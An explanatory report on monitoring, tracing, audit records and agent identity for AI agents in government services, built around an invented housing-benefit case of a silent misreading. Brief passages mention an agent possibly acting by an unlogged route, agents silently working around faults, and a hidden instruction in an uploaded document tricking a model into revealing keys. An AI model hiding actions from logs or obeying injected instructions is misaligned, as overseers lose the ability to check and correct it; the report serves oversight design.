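# Monitoring, real-time failure detection and traceability for AI agents in public services

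## AI agents in public services and what accountability asks of them

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. A language model by itself only produces text, but an agent is connected to other systems, so it can query a database, change a file, order a payment or send a letter, then use the result to choose its next step. Governments are starting to use agents for desk work that officials used to do. Agencies have to see what the agent is doing and catch its mistakes before someone loses money or a home. They also have to be able to show a claimant or a court, perhaps a year later, how a particular result came about.

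The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gave a similar definition in a February 2026 working paper. In that definition, quoted by Inria (2026), a French computing research institute, agents act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy" and use tools as needed to reach specific goals. Chatbots and rule-based automation are both borderline cases under this definition, and both are easier to hold to account.

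GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, answers questions in everyday language using official guidance. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), it does not attempt to give advice, and it indicates when users should check the original page. A wrong reply can badly mislead someone, but it does not change any government records.

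A conventional rule-based benefits system can recalculate an award and print the letter overnight with nobody watching. However, its programmers fixed the steps in advance, the same inputs give the same output, and anyone with the code can find the rule behind a result. Such systems have done great harm, as benefit scandals in the Netherlands and Michigan showed, but people could find the fault in the written design. With an AI agent, staff write the goal and the limits, and the model works out the steps afresh in each case. Language models have some randomness built in, so two attempts at the same file can take different routes.

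### What agents may do unaided in late 2026

Ukraine lets Diia.AI, the assistant in the state's online service portal and app, complete transactions. When a person types a request for an income certificate, the agent fills in the data and sends the document to the person's email and portal account, according to *A year of AI-driven transformation* by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. With *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), the ministry added residency certificates for adults and children, and automatic notices of traffic fines with a payment link, though drivers still make the payment themselves. The service, which the ministry calls an open beta, had more than 200,000 users and had delivered over 6,000 certificates as of March 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, so most people were evidently using it for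 something else. The stakes are fairly low because a certificate mostly restates what the state already has on file.

German municipalities have tried agents much closer to decisions about who gets what, and under tighter limits. The federal digital ministry ran 20 pilot projects in 19 municipalities between March and May 2026. According to the OECD's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), the agents check applications for completeness, request missing documents, analyse files and prepare proposals for official decisions. The ministry's results report, *Deutschland kann KI*, states that no pilot involved a fully autonomous case decision or an automatically generated official notice, and that human caseworkers kept final review and release. For housing benefit in the town of Nettetal, the system still required a check by a second person.

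Within those limits, the systems varied widely. BMDS sorts them into reactive assistants that turn a recording into minutes, guided agents that plan their own intermediate steps inside set boundaries, and highly autonomous systems with read and write access to other software. The most autonomous ones can also detect a technical fault, work around it and continue. This is convenient for the office, but people who rely on error messages may not learn that something went wrong.

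The results were also mixed. In the district of Borken, an agent working on applications for care funding reached 76.7% accuracy at separating, naming and classifying documents, and 60% at the harder task of checking applicants' assets. The target was above 90%. BMDS attributes the shortfall to the volume of data and the short pilot, and plans a second round with more start-ups. In *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, Menhard (2026) criticises German offices for storing information in documents rather than as machine-readable data, and the ministry for promoting opaque, error-prone agents instead of fixing this. She has a point about where errors come from, because an agent that receives income as a labelled number in a database doesn't have to extract it from a payslip, where it could misread it.

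Britain is moving more slowly from chatbots that answer questions to agents that act. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes experimental work on passing users from the GOV.UK chatbot to a department's own agent. The AI company Anthropic is also building an employment assistant for GOV.UK that is meant to guide people through government processes as well as answer their questions. Use will be optional, and the pilot was expected to start later in 2026, according to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*.

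The German arrangement, in which a person approves every important decision, depends on having enough staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing and contract cuts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. If Rojas is right about the budget, automated monitoring has to do the checking that German caseworkers still do themselves.

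Officials from several countries have formed an OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government to work out how to govern with these systems in practice. In *Governing with agentic AI*, an OECD post from September 2026, the members write that their laws and administrative traditions differ, but they agree that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep the systems safe, secure and trustworthy. They use "agentic AI" to mean systems of several co-ordinated agents, in which a person sets the goal and boundaries but does not direct each step.

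### An invented case

In this made-up example, an agent does more than the German pilots allow. A city's housing office uses it to review awards of housing benefit. A tenant uploads a new payslip. The agent reads it, queries the tax authority's record, recalculates the award, updates the case and sends the tenant a letter. The payslip shows pay of 1,200 for the month, but the agent mistakes this for weekly pay and calculates a yearly income of 62,400 (52 times 1,200) instead of 14,400 (12 times 1,200). Under the office's rules, 62,400 is far too high for the existing award, so the agent cuts the benefit.

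Everything the agent does on this task, from the instruction to the letter, is one *run*. Each request it makes to another system, such as the tax query or the order to send the letter, is a *tool call*. Every tool call succeeds. The tax system replies, the case system accepts the new figure, the arithmetic is correct for the number that went in, and the letter is polite and well formed. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong result that produces no error message and looks like normal work.

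### What an official act needs

Administrative law varies between countries, but an official act that affects someone generally needs a legal basis, reasons, a record, a route of appeal, and somebody who is accountable for it. Public bodies can resemble companies in structure and in many of their tasks, but Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that exceptionally strict requirements of fair process and documentation set them apart.

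The housing office has a statutory power to revise an award, but the agent has only a login to the system. When programmers fix the steps, this difference hardly matters, because a lawyer can check the rules against the statute before the system goes live. An agent's steps can't be read until the run is over. Rystrøm and colleagues note that even an agent that merely compiles evidence makes "discretionary micro-decisions" about what to include and how to present it. Quite possibly nobody considered whether this agent was authorised to treat a single payslip as proof of a year's income.

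The letter states that the tenant's income is too high, which may be a formally adequate reason. But the decision depended on reading "1,200" as a weekly amount, which the letter does not mention. Asking the model afterwards why it cut the award does not solve this, because the model generates a new answer that may not match what happened in the run.

Agencies will be in trouble if they confuse three kinds of record. The *case record* is the office's official file on the claim, which now holds an income of 62,400 and a copy of the letter. The *trace* is the time-ordered technical record of the run, including the calls to the model, the tool calls and their results. Only the trace can show that the error began with the payslip and not with the tax data or the formula. An *audit trail* is broader than either, and consists of the records from which an outsider can establish who or what did what,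 when, and on what authority. Keeping every record is not enough, because the volume can make them hard to use. In Borken, the system processed about 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models handle) for a single 75-page application, which is more than any caseworker will read.

An appeal helps only a person who realises there is something to contest. Our tenant might well spot 62,400 on the letter, if the letter gives the figure, but someone whose award drops by a tenth because of a subtler error might not notice. An agent can also misread one employer's payslips for weeks before the first complaint arrives. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found mechanisms for citizen feedback or complaints about government AI in only 8 of 36 member countries. People also have ordinary rights of appeal, but an appeal body sees only the cases they bring to it, one at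 a time.

Responsibility for an AI agent can be disputed because several organisations are involved, and each can blame the others. One firm may supply the language model and another the software around it. Both are *providers*, the organisations that build or supply the AI system, while the housing office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The German pilots partly addressed this with an agreement that made the municipality the operator, with formal final responsibility for the use of data. Formal responsibility is useful, but it does not guarantee that anybody checked the agent's work. A caseworker who approves 200 proposals a day is responsible for all of them but may have examined few. BMDS itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without thinking, and wants staff trained to resist it.

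An AI agent's mistakes can be easier to trace than a human clerk's. A clerk who misreads a payslip usually leaves only the wrong number, with no evidence of the misreading, while an agent's every query and intermediate result can easily be logged. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the well-documented procedures of public offices may, in theory, make automation and its oversight easier there than elsewhere. Whether this happens in practice depends on what the agency decides to record and check, and it has to decide before the agent handles its first case.

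### Monitoring, failure detection and traceability

*Runtime monitoring* is automated observation of an agent while it is working. It mainly serves the people who operate the system. In the invented case, a basic monitor would show a few successful tool calls and a normal duration and cost. The operators would learn that the service is up, but this would not help the tenant.

*Real-time failure detection* is monitoring that flags a failing run in time to stop it or pass it to a person. A check that compares 62,400 with the earnings in the tax record protects the tenant only if it runs in time to hold the letter back. By the next morning, the tenant has already had the bad news. *Escalation* means handing the run to a person or to a stronger check. A detector is judged by its *detection rate*, or recall, which is the share of failing runs that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, which is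 the share of sound runs that it flags. Both rates matter because an office could catch every error by flagging every run, but caseworkers would then have to review every run themselves.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow a public decision back to its inputs, its rules, the versions of the systems involved and the people responsible. It lets the claimant, the appeal tribunal, the auditor and perhaps a committee of inquiry examine the decision afterwards. The system has to record this information while the agent is running, because tool calls can't be logged retrospectively.

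An agency can have monitoring, real-time failure detection or traceability without the other two. Many software teams have dashboards that would not detect a weekly wage used in place of a monthly one. A good detector could stop the tenant's letter without leaving a record of why, and a perfect trace of the run would not by itself keep the tenant out of arrears.

### Why testing before launch cannot replace them

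It would be simpler to test an agent thoroughly before release and do without most of the monitoring and traceability systems. Such testing usually relies on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether existing agent benchmarks could give a public body the information it needs.

The criteria draw on seven strands of theory about public administration and automation. A suitable benchmark should consist of meaningful, realistic tasks, with each task's output feeding the next. Public bodies should actually perform these tasks, or the tasks should fall under the same requirements as those they do perform. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups of people fairly. Linked tasks matter a great deal in the housing case. The agent might score 97% on a test of payslip reading alone, and the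 office would still not know whether any later step catches the other 3%.

For the survey, the researchers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences for papers on language-model agents and benchmarks. After removing duplicates, they had 1,312 papers, though their introduction gives 1,304. A language model labelled the papers against the criteria. To check its labels, the researchers labelled a sample of 54 papers by hand, with two people labelling each paper, and revised the instructions over three rounds.

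No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector. The fields listed for these eight are judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, and do not include benefit claims. Of the papers, 20.7% reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

The model and the human annotators agreed poorly on whether a benchmark was process-based, with the model labelling 27.3% of papers that way and the annotators 8.8%. This error makes the literature look better than it is, so it does not threaten the main finding. The paper treats the model's general leniency as reassuring, but the model was stricter than the annotators on public-sector relevance (15.2% against 23.5%) and may have missed some relevant benchmarks. Even so, it is very unlikely that a complete benchmark was overlooked, because it would have to report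 both cost and fairness, and only one paper in the whole collection did.

The paper calls for better benchmarks, which will presumably come, but they would still leave a gap because a benchmark score is an average over test cases. If the housing agent gets 99% of reviews right and handles 50,000 a year, about 500 households receive a wrong decision, and the score doesn't show which ones. The office also can't give a tenant the score as the reason for a decision. Conditions change after launch too, for example when an employer redesigns its payslips or the provider updates the model. Local practice also differs from the test conditions. In the care-application pilots in Cologne, Berlin and the district of Heinsberg, the system had to accommodate fields that particular municipalities required.

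GDS seems to have reached a similar view about GOV.UK Chat, a much simpler product that cannot alter anyone's benefit. It tested the chatbot in pilots and brought in outside security experts, including the government's AI Security Institute. It then released the chatbot without publicity on 26 March 2026 so that staff could observe real use and confirm that the safety measures worked as planned. By the official launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. GDS continues to monitor the answers.

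## What the record of an agent's work must contain

People who run a chatbot can learn a good deal from users' questions and the chatbot's answers. But the housing office's agent does most of its work between receiving the instruction and producing the letter, so checking it requires the trace, which records those intermediate steps. Software engineers have long kept traces, mainly to find out why a request to a large website was slow or failed. The format suits agents fairly well, but engineers did not design it to show a tribunal that a decision was lawful.

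### How a trace comes about

A trace consists of *spans*, each of which records one piece of work, such as a query to the tax authority. A span holds its start and end times, its identifier, the identifier of the span that triggered it (its parent), and labelled values such as the name of the tool. The vocabulary goes back to Dapper, a system that Google described in 2010, according to a report by the software vendor Kovrr, *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026).

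When the housing agent receives a task, the software around it opens the first span and assigns an identifier to the whole run. Each model call, tool call and retrieval (a search for relevant passages in a store of documents) then opens a span beneath the one that caused it, and that span closes when the reply arrives. Since each span except the first has one parent, the entries form a tree with the run at the top. A plain log could hold the same events in order, but AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, describes logs as easy to produce and hard to read at volume. Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents work, includes every read and write of this memory among the events to log.

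*A²E* (2026) describes an auditing system in which monitoring code, rather than the model, writes the entries in the record. The code detects when the agent's framework, the software kit that developers used to build it, starts or finishes an operation. Because the resulting trace doesn't rely on the agent to describe its own work, it is better evidence than an account that the model gives afterwards.

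The tree breaks easily where one agent hands work to another, since the second agent may run on a different server and start a separate log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents do this, so engineers have to join the logs of all the agents a request reached in order to follow it. The usual remedy is to send the trace's identifier along with the request. *Traccia* (2026), which presents a monitoring platform for AI systems, does so with W3C Trace Context, a standard web header, so that the second agent's spans attach to the first agent's tree. Both sides have to support this. When the housing agent queries the tax authority, the office's trace contains the question and the answer, but not the authority's own processing unless the two bodies have agreed to connect their records.

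Tools from different suppliers can read each other's spans only if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a format for sending traces and a standard vocabulary for their contents. Its *semantic conventions* for generative AI define a span for each agent invocation, model call and tool call, with token use and duration as separate measurements. A model call's span should be named after the operation and the requested model, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Agent spans have names such as "invoke_agent" and "execute_tool".

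These conventions are usable but unfinished. The project moved them into their own repository in June 2026 so that they could change on their own schedule, but had made no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). The agent spans still had the status "Development" in October, according to the consultancy Kanerika.

A developer who uses OpenAI's models can switch on tracing with a single line of code, but the trace includes the text of prompts and replies only if the developer also enables content capture, as the database company Greptime (2026) points out. Without that setting, the office would learn which model ran, for how long and with how many tokens, but not the text it received or produced.

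### The housing-benefit run as a trace

The invented run might produce the six entries below if content capture is on. The table leaves out the short model calls in which the agent chose each tool.

| Entry | Parent | Operation | What went in | What came out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agent invocation | "Review this award after a new payslip" | Award cut, letter sent | OK |
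| 2 | 1 | Model call: read payslip | Payslip: "Pay for the month: 1,200" | Amount 1,200; period *weekly* (**the error**) | OK |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call: tax query | Tenant's tax number | Last year's earnings: 14,100 | OK |
| 4 | 1 | Tool call: recalculate award | Yearly income 62,400 | A lower award | OK |
| 5 | 1 | Tool call: update case | Income 62,400 and the lower award | Accepted | OK |
| 6 | 1 | Tool call: send letter | Text of the letter | Accepted | OK |

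Entry 2 shows the mistake because it puts the monthly payslip next to the model's reading of it. Entry 4 offers only a clue, which an investigator might catch by comparing the yearly income with the payslip. Entry 3 is awkward for the office because it proves that the agent had a figure close to the tenant's true income before it changed the award, and that no later step compared the two.

If the developer had left content capture off, the fourth and fifth columns would be empty and the trace would consist of six operations marked OK. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that "HTTP 200", the code a web service returns when a request succeeds, is not evidence that the result was correct. The paper adds that agents often fail long after the cause, for instance when an outdated item in memory at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. An office that keeps only the last few steps before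 a letter would miss the cause of such a failure.

The agent's design also affects how easily a reviewer can find the error. If the developer had told the model to return only a yearly income, entry 2 would read "62,400" and the word "weekly" would not appear anywhere in the trace. Asking the model for the amount and the pay period as separate values takes almost no extra work and lets a reviewer find the error in seconds. The trace still would not explain why the model mistook a monthly amount for a weekly one, but the office can correct the award without knowing this.

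### What a public body has to add

An engineer could repair the agent with the help of that table. A tribunal would find nothing in it about the office's power to revise the award or about who was responsible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws the line in a useful place. A trace records an event, while accountability evidence connects the authority for an action, the policy behind it, the change it made and the responsible person to a procedure that can question the action and alter its consequences. For the housing office, this means adding at least the following to the engineer's trace:

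- The case number, in the form that the case system uses. Otherwise a clerk who receives a complaint has to guess which of thousands of runs produced the letter.
- The legal rule that the agent applied, and its version. Benefit rates and thresholds often change from year to year, and an appeal in May about a decision in March turns on the rule that governed the March decision.
- The versions of the model, the prompt (the office's written instructions to the model) and the tools. A model's name may not be enough, because a provider can put an updated model behind the same name.
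- The data as they stood at the time, including the payslip and the tax authority's reply.
- The permissions in force during the run. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system record these at the start, together with the agent's objectives, constraints, configuration and governing policies.
- Human approvals, overrides and corrections, which the same framework places inside the trace. The office should also keep what the approver saw. A caseworker who saw only "income 62,400, award too high" had no fair chance of catching the error.
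- The action's effect in the outside system, such as the new payment amount and the date on which the letter went out.

The data behind an agent's decision can be lost when another system updates its records. If the tax authority corrects an entry in June, the same query in July returns the corrected figure, and the agent's March decision may look inexplicable or, worse, correct. The office can store a copy of each reply, or just a version number if the other system keeps its old versions. *Agent System Operations* (2026) recommends saving checkpoints of an agent's state for this kind of purpose and gives the example of coding agents, whose code repositories already keep every revision. Few benefit databases are likely to do the same. Information the agent recalls from memory is also difficult to trace, because OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture how fresh it was, as *Towards an Agent Operating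 System* notes.

Recording the effect of an action also takes care, because "accepted" in entry 6 may mean only that the letter joined a print queue. TinyFish describes an Internet-Draft, a proposal without official standing, that would require two linked records for any high-risk action that changes something. The system would record an authorisation before the action and an outcome after it, with enough shared detail to show if either was missing. In the housing case, an authorisation without an outcome would prompt someone to check whether the letter was sent. An outcome without an authorisation would be more serious, because nobody could show that the agent had been allowed to act.

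Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they act. *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4*, by Real Story Group, an analyst firm that advises buyers of marketing software, sharply criticises treating this text as the explanation that the law requires. It argues that a 4,000-token log that is "half-hallucinated" does not prove to a compliance officer that an agent followed a rule. That seems right, but the text is still worth keeping. In the housing run, it might well contain the phrase "weekly pay of 1,200", which would be a good lead even if the rest were wrong.

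### What agent frameworks record today

Most agencies will rely on the tracing built into their supplier's framework rather than write their own. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academic institutions and civil society groups, reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records enterprises need to monitor their agents. The gap is presumably wider for public bodies, which also need records of case numbers, rule versions and approvals.

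Some frameworks record much of what an agent does. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a pilot study comparing how suppliers' traces support the reconstruction of decisions, describes what each supplier says it provides. Amazon's Bedrock service returns a trace of the agent's steps with every response. OpenAI's kit for building agents has built-in tracing of model output, tool calls, handovers between agents and automatic safety checks.

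But each supplier publishes its own format, and the way to capture the record also varies. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) needed comparable traces from five agent systems. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, it collected the session files after each run had ended. For the OpenAI and Google kits, it used wrappers that recorded each action as it happened. It then converted everything to one layout, which holds the tool's name, its arguments and result, the sender and recipient, the message, the time and the framework of origin. This worked for all five systems, and the obstacle was labour rather than missing information. However, if an office collects the files only after a run, it can use them in an appeal but not to stop a letter from going out.

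Other platforms provide much less. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, and listed eight gaps in what developers can observe. Agentverse had no execution traces, no structured log search and no alerts for unexpected behaviour. It kept only the most recent log entries, replacing old ones as new ones arrived. If a tenant appealed two months after the letter, the evidence would be gone.

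Later analysis cannot make up for steps that a framework does not expose. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes statistical measures of how varied or rigid an agent's behaviour is, but notes that they are only partial when a framework does not expose intermediate steps or tool calls. Real Story Group distinguishes activity logging, which most frameworks offer, from decision traceability, which buyers mostly have to build themselves. Before signing a contract, an agency would be wise to ask the supplier for the full trace of one realistic case. It could then check whether an appeals officer can find the reason for the decision in that trace.

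### How much to log

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that organisations should log agents' work at a useful level of detail instead of capturing "every reasoning step and tool call", and should monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest. Their example is a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, they argue, the costs of storing and processing the logs become impractical.

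Storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle for a benefits office. At roughly four characters a token, the 1.3 million tokens of the Borken application come to some 5 megabytes of plain text. If all 50,000 of the housing office's yearly reviews were as large, the total would be about 260 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Much of that would be repetition, since agents commonly resend earlier material to the model with each new call. Indexing and searching the traces, and having a second model check them, cost more than storage and may still be expensive. But an office can keep a complete record without analysing all of it at once. Srikumar and Nguyen make a stronger point, which is that the data often sit with several organisations that do not share them.

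Engineers traditionally cut the cost of logging by recording only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of network security teams, who learned to log perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Dapper kept one trace in 1,024, which Kovrr explains was sensible because a fault that slows a website down keeps happening, so a later sample will catch it. Sampling is unsuitable for recording who authorised an agent's actions, because the sample may omit the particular action that someone later needs to check.

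Dapper's rate would preserve about 49 of the housing office's 50,000 reviews, and the tenant's review would have less than one chance in a thousand of being among them. If 500 of the reviews were wrong, the sample would have a 61% chance of containing none of them. Engineers sometimes wait until runs are over and then keep those that were slow or produced an error. This method would also discard the tenant's run, since all six entries are marked OK.

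A sample of runs is enough to estimate average cost or speed, but the office needs every tool call, input and result for any run that can change what a person receives or owes. The advice not to capture every tool call is therefore wrong for public services, at least for calls that feed into a decision. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, for example by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, and calls to these tools are the ones that cause harm. Their proposal to set the level of monitoring by risk is sound, and it would let an office keep far less about an assistant that writes up minutes than about one that checks applicants' assets.

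The second objection to full capture is privacy, and it is harder to answer. A payslip shows a name, an address and perhaps a deduction for union dues or a period of sick pay. Once the agent has read it, the same details may appear in several model calls, in a system that software engineers open every day. *Soei* (2026), a study of monitoring for AI agents that write software, found 1,326 records containing secrets, which in software work usually means passwords and access keys, in its researchers' own session data. Benefit files contain different material, but a system that records everything the model reads will also record any private details in them.

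*Traccia* offers masking as a remedy, replacing personal data with a blank before the trace leaves the agency's system. It finds the data by matching patterns, which should work well for tax numbers and email addresses, because they have a fixed form, but badly for a sentence in which a tenant mentions an illness. Masking can also destroy evidence. A rule that blanked out amounts of pay would remove the 1,200 from entry 2, which the tenant's best argument depends on.

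It is probably better to store the payslip only in the case system and put its reference number in the trace. Engineers could then see timings and errors without reading anyone's payslip, and an appeals officer with the right access could open the document. The arrangement fails if someone replaces or deletes the document, so the rules on access and retention have to cover both systems.

Even a complete record may be of little use to the person it concerns. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns against treating maximal logging as the solution to weak accountability. An exhaustive trace can be unintelligible to a user, unavailable to others affected by the decision, or unconnected to any body that could order a remedy. It can also contain more information about staff and claimants than the dispute requires. For example, it might record how long each caseworker spends on an approval. An auditor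 would want these times because four-second approvals suggest that nobody is reading the proposals, but a manager could use them to rank staff by speed and so encourage hasty approvals.

### The case for a shared format

Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on what a trace should contain, including the model, the tools and the data that the agent accessed, so that monitoring works the same way everywhere. They want privacy protections in the format from the start, covering what goes into the log, who can see it and how long it stays there. Arize AI's *Why agent telemetry needs standards* adds that with a shared standard, a company could set up tracing once and avoid locking its data into one supplier's product. Arize sells monitoring software and has an interest in the matter, but its argument is good, and it is stronger for governments than for companies. An agency may change suppliers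 while appeals against the old system's decisions are still pending. A national auditor may have to examine agents in dozens of agencies, and without a standard would need a separate tool for each.

Agreeing on terms for these records is difficult. In LangSmith, a widely used tracing product, a "run" is a single step, not a whole task, and one trace can hold up to 25,000 runs, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*. Arize's work with Google uses a second vocabulary, OpenInference, alongside OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has separate pages for Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and OpenAI because the suppliers' services differ.

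Two agencies can both follow the OpenTelemetry standard and still produce traces that do not match, because their tools may use different versions of its naming conventions. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tools that use version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep emitting the same names by default and to offer the newest ones as an option, which keeps customers' dashboards from breaking. Each trace should therefore record which version of the conventions it uses. *A²E* handles such differences with an adapter for each framework, which translates the framework's events into a common set of terms. This is practical, but someone has to maintain the adapters, and a supplier's update can presumably break one without anybody noticing at first.

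Agencies are deploying agents now, so waiting for a finished standard would still be a mistake. Wang recommends adopting the conventions even though they are unfinished. For the legal fields, governments could borrow an idea from OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, which expects individual frameworks to follow the common standard and define their own extensions. A group of agencies could define a shared extension for case numbers, rule versions and approvals, and let each country fill in its own statutes.

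Using common names for fields does not ensure that the fields are filled in. TinyFish observes that a log cannot show whether an action was authorised if recording the authorisation was optional. The housing office could set the software that sends its letters to reject any order from the agent that lacks a case number, a rule version or a valid permission.

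## Keeping the record attributable, intact and lawful

A permission check works only if the software that sends the letters can identify who is making the request. The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's username and password. But if the housing agent logs in as a caseworker and changes the tenant's income to 62,400, the case system records the change as hers, and nobody reading the entry can tell whether she made it herself. She may have to answer for a decision she never saw, and a colleague who made a bad change by hand could blame the agent. The agent can also open everything her login can, perhaps every housing file in the city, although its task concerns one tenant.

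People commonly share their logins with agents in this way, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST. The post criticizes sharing because it undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. Static keys, the long passwords that one program presents to another, have a similar weakness because they do not prove identity. Anyone who finds a key can use it, and developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs.

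Using a shared service account, which belongs to a system rather than a person, at least keeps the agent's actions from being logged under a caseworker's name. But those actions can still be hard to attribute, as an invented case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows. A firm's mail server lists four emails with attachments from its agent's account, while the agent's own log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Because the account is shared, it is impossible to tell from the records which of these happened.

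### Identities and delegated authority

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that connect an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) attached identifiers to single instances of a system, such as one chat session, as a registration identifies one particular Boeing 747. The housing office needs this level of detail to identify the run that cut this tenant's award. During an incident, identifiers would also let an operator act against the agent causing harm, though attackers could steal them (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025).

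Any program can give another's name, so the agent also needs a *credential*, usually a secret cryptographic key, to prove that the name is its own. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and says that the language model itself must never have access to them. The surrounding software holds the key instead, so a malicious instruction hidden in an uploaded document cannot trick the model into revealing it.

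Identity still leaves open what the agent may do and on whose behalf. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, answer this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These are the widely used standards that let someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without handing over a password. Their design uses three tokens, which are small signed digital documents:

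- The user's ID token identifies the person. It is the same token that an ordinary login produces.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token authorises that agent to act for that person. It refers to the other two tokens, sets out the limits and an expiry time, and carries the person's digital signature.

When the agent makes a request, the receiving service checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together, and checks that the request is within the limits. In the housing office, a caseworker's delegation token might, until 6 p.m. that day, allow the agent to read one tenant's file, query that tenant's tax record and propose a new award. The case system could then record the agent and the caseworker separately. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does this with two standard fields in the access token, one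 for the agent and one for the person it represents.

South and colleagues argue that plain-language instructions to the model are too imprecise to set an agent's limits, because people and models can read a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently in different contexts. They suggest that a model translate the official's wishes into formal rules, which the official reviews and ordinary software enforces. Such rules work best for resources, such as one database or folder, because software can list those, and are weaker for tasks. They would not have helped the tenant, because the agent had permission to enter an income and entered the wrong one.

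Officials also cannot delegate powers they lack. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an approach that suits government well. It checks an agent's authority against the same versioned organisational record that governs human delegates. Before issuing a single-use credential, it also checks the action against a per-transaction limit and a running total. Many public bodies already list which grade of official may decide what. If the housing office added its agent to that list with a daily ceiling on total reductions, a run of reductions based on misread payslips would stop at the ceiling.

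The housing agent may pass part of the work to another agent, for example one that specialises in reading documents. If it forwarded its own token, the second agent would gain power over the tenant's award. It should instead obtain a narrower token that only allows reading one payslip. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic methods that prevent any later handover from widening the permission. A model may still choose the token's scope, so it could grant more permissions than the second agent needs, but never more than it holds itself.

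Withdrawing authority is harder when agents share a helper agent. If a caseworker leaves, the office has to cancel what she delegated without disabling a document-reading agent that other teams use. VERA, one system in the survey, treats each delegation as a link in a network. It can remove one link, and the shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to that agent.

Human approval needs the same care. In another part of Zhao's invented case, a click under an employee's account confirms an email in the agent's chat window. The agent logs the confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. Zhao treats this as a breach of the firm's policy, because the agent's log shows only that a click occurred under someone's account. Kasselman and colleagues likewise require the agent to turn a click into a grant from that server before it acts. The grant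 for the tenant's letter should name the tenant and the new amount, or the agent could use it for a different letter. Oddly, according to Zhao, the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action requested but not its details, so a record with only those fields would leave out the 62,400.

Asking for approval at every step would wear people out. NIST compares the problem to attackers flooding someone with login prompts until they accept one. Zhao prefers that a person approve a defined batch of actions. That is reasonable for twenty appointment reminders, but I would not extend it to twenty benefit cuts.

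None of this is a finished standard. In February, NIST asked the public how agents' actions could be logged verifiably and tied back to a human's authorisation, in a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the responses and was still inviting comments, and the demonstration project was still at the planning stage (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*; "SI", for Super Intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI). An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version in September.

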